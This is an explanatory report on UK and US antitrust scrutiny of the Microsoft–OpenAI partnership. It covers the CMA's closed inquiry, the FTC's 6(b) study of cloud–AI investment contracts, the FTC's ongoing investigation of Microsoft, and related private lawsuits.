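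Curling's summary is unfair in one respect, since the CMA had expressly declined to say everything was fine. The timing does not prove political interference, because Microsoft announced the new compute terms in the same month that Gurr arrived, and those terms gave the CMA a non-political reason to close the case. The political climate may still have mattered, and Macfarlanes thinks the CMA may have been relieved to avoid a contentious review when the government wanted investment.

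The complaint about delay is stronger. The formal inquiry began on 4 March 2025 and ended the next day, according to the timetable in the CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023). All the earlier work was preliminary, so the deadlines for a first-stage merger review did not apply to it.

Bamford said the CMA was "not blind to the length of time" the case had taken, according to ITPro's *The CMA just dropped its probe into the Microsoft–OpenAI deal*. He blamed the case's complexity, the changing arrangements between the companies, and a wish on both sides to keep talking as they changed.

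The business law firm Weil also criticises the delay, but it argues that the CMA's powers are too broad and too unpredictable, whereas Foxglove wanted the CMA to use them more. The CMA had opened five inquiries into AI partnerships since December 2023 and found in four of them that it had no jurisdiction. Weil objects that the companies in those four cases had to wait between two and fifteen months to learn this.

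### Reform of the test

The government has so far moved in the direction business wanted. In January 2026 it proposed replacing the open-ended test for material influence with a closed list of criteria. Linklaters' *Government proposes amends to UK competition regime* describes this as a modest change compared with the fixed thresholds used elsewhere.

On 10 March, the CMA (2026) published *Refining our Competition Regime Consultation*, its response to the consultation. The CMA supported closed lists for both material influence and de facto control, and saw no need to add to the factors the government had suggested.

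The test has not yet changed in law. On 13 May the government announced a Competition Reform Bill, which would clarify the CMA's jurisdiction over mergers, according to its background notes to the *King's Speech 2026* (2026). The law firm Osborne Clarke reported that officials were still analysing the consultation responses. No further progress on the bill is publicly known.

How the final list treats supply contracts matters a lot for AI partnerships. If the list includes them, the CMA could still find that a developer's dependence on one company for compute amounts to material influence. If it leaves them out, an investor with a small stake could have a great deal of practical power without coming under merger control. In either case, the CMA would still have to act within the four-month limit, which the consultation's questions about merger jurisdiction did not cover.

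## Dependence and exclusivity without a merger: the US study and investigation

The FTC could examine Microsoft's contracts with OpenAI without first finding a merger, because Congress has given it the power to study an industry without accusing anyone. In January 2024 it used that power to demand documents about the partnership. Later that year it opened a separate antitrust investigation of Microsoft, which covers much more than OpenAI. The study ended without a legal judgment, and the investigation has not yet led to one.

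### Why there was no pre-merger filing

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies must notify the FTC and the Justice Department of certain large deals before completing them. Microsoft did not do this for its investment in OpenAI, and no official explanation is publicly known. The best account comes from one unnamed person quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft’s answer to OpenAI inquiry* (2023), who said that the investment did not amount to control under US law and that OpenAI was a non-profit, so the rule exempting purchases of "noncorporate entities" applied. Fortune (2023) carried the same account, so its report is not independent confirmation.

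The second reason is imprecise. A non-profit can be a corporation, and in any case Microsoft invested in a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI Global, LLC. The notification rules treat an LLC (a limited liability company) as non-corporate. An investor in an LLC has to notify only if it gains a right to at least half of the profits, or at least half of the assets if the company is dissolved. Both reasons therefore probably mean that Microsoft's share was below half. Press reports of a 49% stake are consistent with this, but outsiders cannot verify them. FTC staff wrote in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), the report on the agency's study, that they knew of no public disclosure of the nature of Microsoft's ownership.

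Large technology companies often make deals that need no notification. An earlier FTC study, published in 2021, counted 616 such deals by Microsoft, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google over about a decade. Of these, 94 were above the size threshold but did not have to be notified for other reasons. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC from 2021 to January 2025, said when the study was published that the agency might have created loopholes that let deals "fly under the radar".

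The Clayton Act applies even to deals that companies do not have to report, so such a deal can still be illegal. GZERO Media reported in 2023 that some experts thought the FTC had authority over the partnership even though Microsoft was only an investor.

The explanation given in 2023 would not cover the shares Microsoft received in October 2025. OpenAI's for-profit arm is now a corporation, and acquiring a large amount of a corporation's voting shares can require notification even if the acquirer does not gain control. These filings are confidential, so it is unclear whether Microsoft made one or relied on an exemption.

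### What a 6(b) study can and cannot do

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency order companies to answer written questions about their business, conduct and relations with other companies, even without a specific law-enforcement purpose. A 6(b) study cannot block a deal, strike down a contract or find that anyone broke the law. But the FTC can use what it learns to open an investigation or support an existing one, as Fortune (2024) pointed out when the study began.

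The FTC sent its orders in January 2024 to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet. They concerned three partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. Each company had to provide five groups of material:

1. the agreements, and its strategic reasons for making them;
2. evidence of its influence over its partner in practice, including over product launches, prices and staff;
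3. its senior managers' analyses of how the deal would affect competition;
4. documents about exclusivity, privileged access and competition in cloud computing and AI;
5. anything on these subjects that it had given to other authorities, including foreign ones.

The second group covers much the same ground as the CMA's inquiry into control. But the FTC was not applying a legal test for control, so its staff could describe the contracts without deciding whether they amounted to it.

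The companies provided evidence until September 2024, and staff added public information up to January 2025. The FTC published the report on 17 January, three days before President Trump took office. Staff wrote that they had not assessed whether anyone had acted illegally.

The FTC also had to protect the companies' confidential information, so its report is hard to use as evidence about Microsoft. Many findings concern "at least one" partnership or an unnamed cloud company. Even a finding about "multiple" partnerships could cover only the two involving Anthropic. These findings show what contracts of this kind can contain, but attributing them to Microsoft would require other evidence.

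### How the contracts bind the partners

FTC staff used the term "circular spending" for money that leaves a cloud company as an investment and returns as revenue. The cloud company invests in an AI developer, which promises to spend a large part of the money on the investor's cloud. Staff compiled these figures from public statements and press reports:

| Partnership | Investment | Developer's promised cloud spending |
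|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

The figure for Microsoft includes $750 million that it reportedly invested in October 2024.

Suppose a cloud company invests $1 billion in a developer, which agrees to spend $800 million of it on the investor's cloud. If providing that computing costs the investor $500 million, the investor has paid a net $700 million for a stake priced at $1 billion. It can also report $800 million of new cloud sales. It risks even less if it can reuse the equipment. One cloud company noted internally that if its partner ran out of money, it could resell the capacity or use it itself, and would at least recover the cost of building it.

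At least one of the companies had said publicly that its investment and its cloud contract were separate and handled by different teams, but internal documents suggested that several of the companies saw the two as linked. One cloud company listed the chance of a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership.

Some of this has an innocent explanation, since an AI developer would spend much of its money on computing anyway, and suppliers in other industries also finance their customers. But if the developer has already promised its business to its investor, another cloud company cannot win it with a lower price.

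Exclusivity terms go further, because they forbid the developer to use other suppliers or sell through them. Microsoft's exclusive position as OpenAI's cloud provider was public from 2019, and the companies ended the last of their exclusive terms in April 2026. Exclusivity sometimes benefited OpenAI. In May 2020 Microsoft announced that it had built a supercomputer with OpenAI, for OpenAI's sole use, and said it was among the five most powerful publicly disclosed machines in the world.

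A parity term lets the developer sell its models itself, but not on better terms than its partner can offer. In at least one partnership, the developer effectively could not release a new model through its own API before the partner's cloud had it, or keep a substantially better model for its own customers. If the partner needed two months to install a finished model, the developer's own customers would also have to wait two months.

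The partnerships also gave cloud companies detailed information about their partners' technology and finances. At least one had access to the text its partner's models produced and planned to train its own models on it. At least one could see its partner's weekly revenue trends and customer numbers. One described its partnership as a "crystal ball" for the infrastructure AI would need in future years.

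Some of Microsoft's access to OpenAI is publicly known. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had "all of the rights to continue the innovation". Microsoft never used its right to appoint an OpenAI director, but Reid Hoffman sat on both companies' boards at the same time for more than three years. After Microsoft gave up its observer seat in 2024, it was still due to receive information from OpenAI.

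Contracts can also provide for the exchange of engineers. In at least one partnership, employees of one company could join the other's teams and spend most of their time there. One company called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technology. The developer gets help when its systems fail, and the cloud company learns how its partner builds leading models. Microsoft and OpenAI have described similar cooperation on chips. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped refine and test Maia, a chip Microsoft designed for AI.

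### Three areas to watch

Section 5 of the FTC report covers three ways these terms might affect competition. The first is access to compute and talent. A cloud company that owns part of one developer may have a reason to limit what it supplies to that developer's rivals. Other cloud companies may find it harder to expand if long contracts tie the biggest customers to their investors.

Compute was scarce. Developers reported waiting months for AI chips in 2023, and Microsoft told investors in July 2024 that its AI capacity was constrained. One cloud company wrote in 2023 that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods. This shortage does not prove foreclosure, because large customers with long contracts would probably have crowded out small ones even if no cloud company had owned a share in its customers. The report contains no clear example of a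 cloud company turning away a developer it could profitably have served, which would be evidence of foreclosure.

The findings on talent are more limited. Few people know how to train the largest models, and staff called it an "open question" whether the partnerships would concentrate those people in a few firms. Their clearest examples came from other deals, such as Microsoft's with Inflection, in which a cloud company directly hired an AI developer's employees.

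The next concern is switching costs, meaning the money and time a developer would lose by moving to another cloud. Some come from contracts, such as a promise to spend a fixed sum with one supplier, and others are technical. For example, software written for Nvidia's chips needs changes before it will run on another company's chips, and Amazon and Google rent out their own chips only through their own clouds.

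For OpenAI, staff pointed to the move to Azure it agreed to in July 2019. A change to its public code in December 2020, labelled "move to azure", suggested that the work was still under way 17 months later. This is weak evidence of how hard the move was, because the change was to the code for GPT-2, an older model that OpenAI may have left until last. OpenAI's later deals with Oracle and Amazon also suggest that it could use other clouds once its contract allowed, so contractual restrictions probably mattered more than the technical difficulty of switching.

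The last concern is that all three cloud companies develop their own AI models and could use sensitive information from a partner to compete with it. One of the five companies described the risk of a cloud company "cloning" its partner's research. Cloud companies also run platforms that offer customers many developers' models, and Microsoft's offered nearly 1,700 in May 2024. A platform's owner can see which models are popular and develop its own versions, whether or not it has invested in the original developer. Staff said the size of this advantage needed more study.

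### Was it speculation?

The staff quoted an argument that Khan made in the *New York Times* in 2023, which resembles their own concerns. Khan wrote that a few powerful companies controlled the cloud services, computing power and data that AI start-ups needed, and warned that they could use this control to exclude or discriminate against rivals, "picking winners and losers".

Two Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, supported publishing the report but dissented from Section 5. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, accepted that a quick and narrow study might have been right for a fast-moving industry, but argued that studying three partnerships for less than a year could not support broad conclusions about the future of AI, or even about those partnerships. He advised readers to skip Section 5 or "read it with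 tremendous skepticism".

In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2025) shared his concerns but valued the detail the report added to what was already public. She suggested that a future study might examine whether contracts between these companies restrict free speech.

Ferguson was right that the study could not show harm to competition. The FTC had questioned only the partners, not the rival developers and cloud companies that would have suffered the harm, and its staff said that analyzing the effects on competition was beyond the report's scope. His criticism is less convincing on switching costs. A contract that requires a developer to spend billions with one supplier makes leaving expensive from the day it is signed, and no forecast is needed to see this. Whether that cost harms anyone else remained speculative.

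Ferguson also thought the partnerships could be harmful. In the same statement, he wanted the FTC to ensure that large technology companies did not control AI developers "in order to blunt any potential competitive threats". Three days later he became chairman and inherited an investigation in which the FTC was asking Microsoft about something very similar.

### The investigation of Microsoft

The FTC opened its antitrust investigation of Microsoft in late 2024, after more than a year of informal interviews with competitors and business partners. According to Fortune (2024), Khan approved a demand for information that ran to hundreds of pages and covered cloud computing, software licensing, cybersecurity and AI. It was a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena. Unlike a 6(b) order, it is part of an investigation that can end in a lawsuit.

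The demand sought information from as far back as 2016, including Microsoft's spending on training models and obtaining data. Holmes reported in *Microsoft’s AI Software Sales, OpenAI Deal Targeted by FTC Probe* that the investigation also covered the OpenAI deal. Fortune (2025) reported in March that staff had continued working on the case under Ferguson and were examining Microsoft's decision to cut funding for its own AI projects after it struck a deal with OpenAI.

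About a third of the questions in the 2024 demand were about AI, according to Bloomberg's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026). They reflected a concern that Microsoft had cancelled some of its own work and relied on OpenAI's software instead, which would have removed a potential competitor.

The 6(b) study had found a similar view at one cloud company, where executives agreed in a meeting that it made no sense to "double-spend" on generative AI when they had already invested in a developer. The report does not reveal whether the company was Microsoft.

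Cutting a budget is not illegal in itself, and a company may sensibly buy what it would otherwise have to build. To challenge the cuts, the FTC would probably have to show that the cancelled projects had a realistic chance of competing with OpenAI. Microsoft could answer that it never stopped competing, since it developed its own Phi models and hired most of Inflection's staff.

In early 2026 the FTC sent demands for information to at least six of Microsoft's competitors in business software and cloud computing. Bloomberg reported that the agency wanted evidence that Microsoft made Windows, Office and other products harder to use on rival clouds. The agency also asked about Microsoft's bundling of AI and security software with Windows and Office. The OpenAI partnership was less prominent in these questions, as far as public accounts show.

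Feiner (2026) described the demands in more detail in The Verge article *Microsoft could be the next Big Tech antitrust target*. They generally contained more than 15 questions, many with several parts. The FTC asked how costly it was to enter Microsoft's markets and how companies competed for customers against a rival that combined AI with a product like Microsoft 365. The stated purpose was to determine whether Microsoft had used "unfair methods of competition", which the FTC Act forbids.

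A Microsoft spokesman told Feiner that the company was cooperating fully and believed its practices promoted competition. He cited the 63% annual growth of Google's cloud business as evidence that the market was competitive. That is a reasonable answer to the complaint about rival clouds, but it does not address the one about Microsoft's cancelled AI projects.

William Kovacic, a former FTC chair, thought that requests like these usually came in the earlier stages of an investigation. Feiner pointed out that the commission, which then had only two members, both Republicans, could end the case quietly. As of early December 2026, the FTC is not publicly known to have sued Microsoft or closed the investigation. (The FTC's inquiry into consumer risks at OpenAI and Anthropic, which Deutscher (2026) described in *FTC reportedly investigating OpenAI, Anthropic over potential consumer risks*, is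 a separate matter.)

### Private lawsuits

Private parties can also sue under US antitrust law, and a proposed class of ChatGPT users sued Microsoft over its exclusive contract with OpenAI. They claimed that Microsoft had undermined OpenAI by forcing it to use only Microsoft's cloud. A federal judge in California dismissed their antitrust claim but refused to send the dispute to private arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. The case was still at an early stage, when judges normally rule on whether a complaint is legally adequate, not on the evidence.

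Elon Musk, who helped to found OpenAI, included antitrust claims in his lawsuit against the company. In May 2026 a jury rejected the suit, which sought $150 billion (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The suit was mainly about OpenAI's move away from its original non-profit form. No final ruling on the antitrust claims is publicly known.
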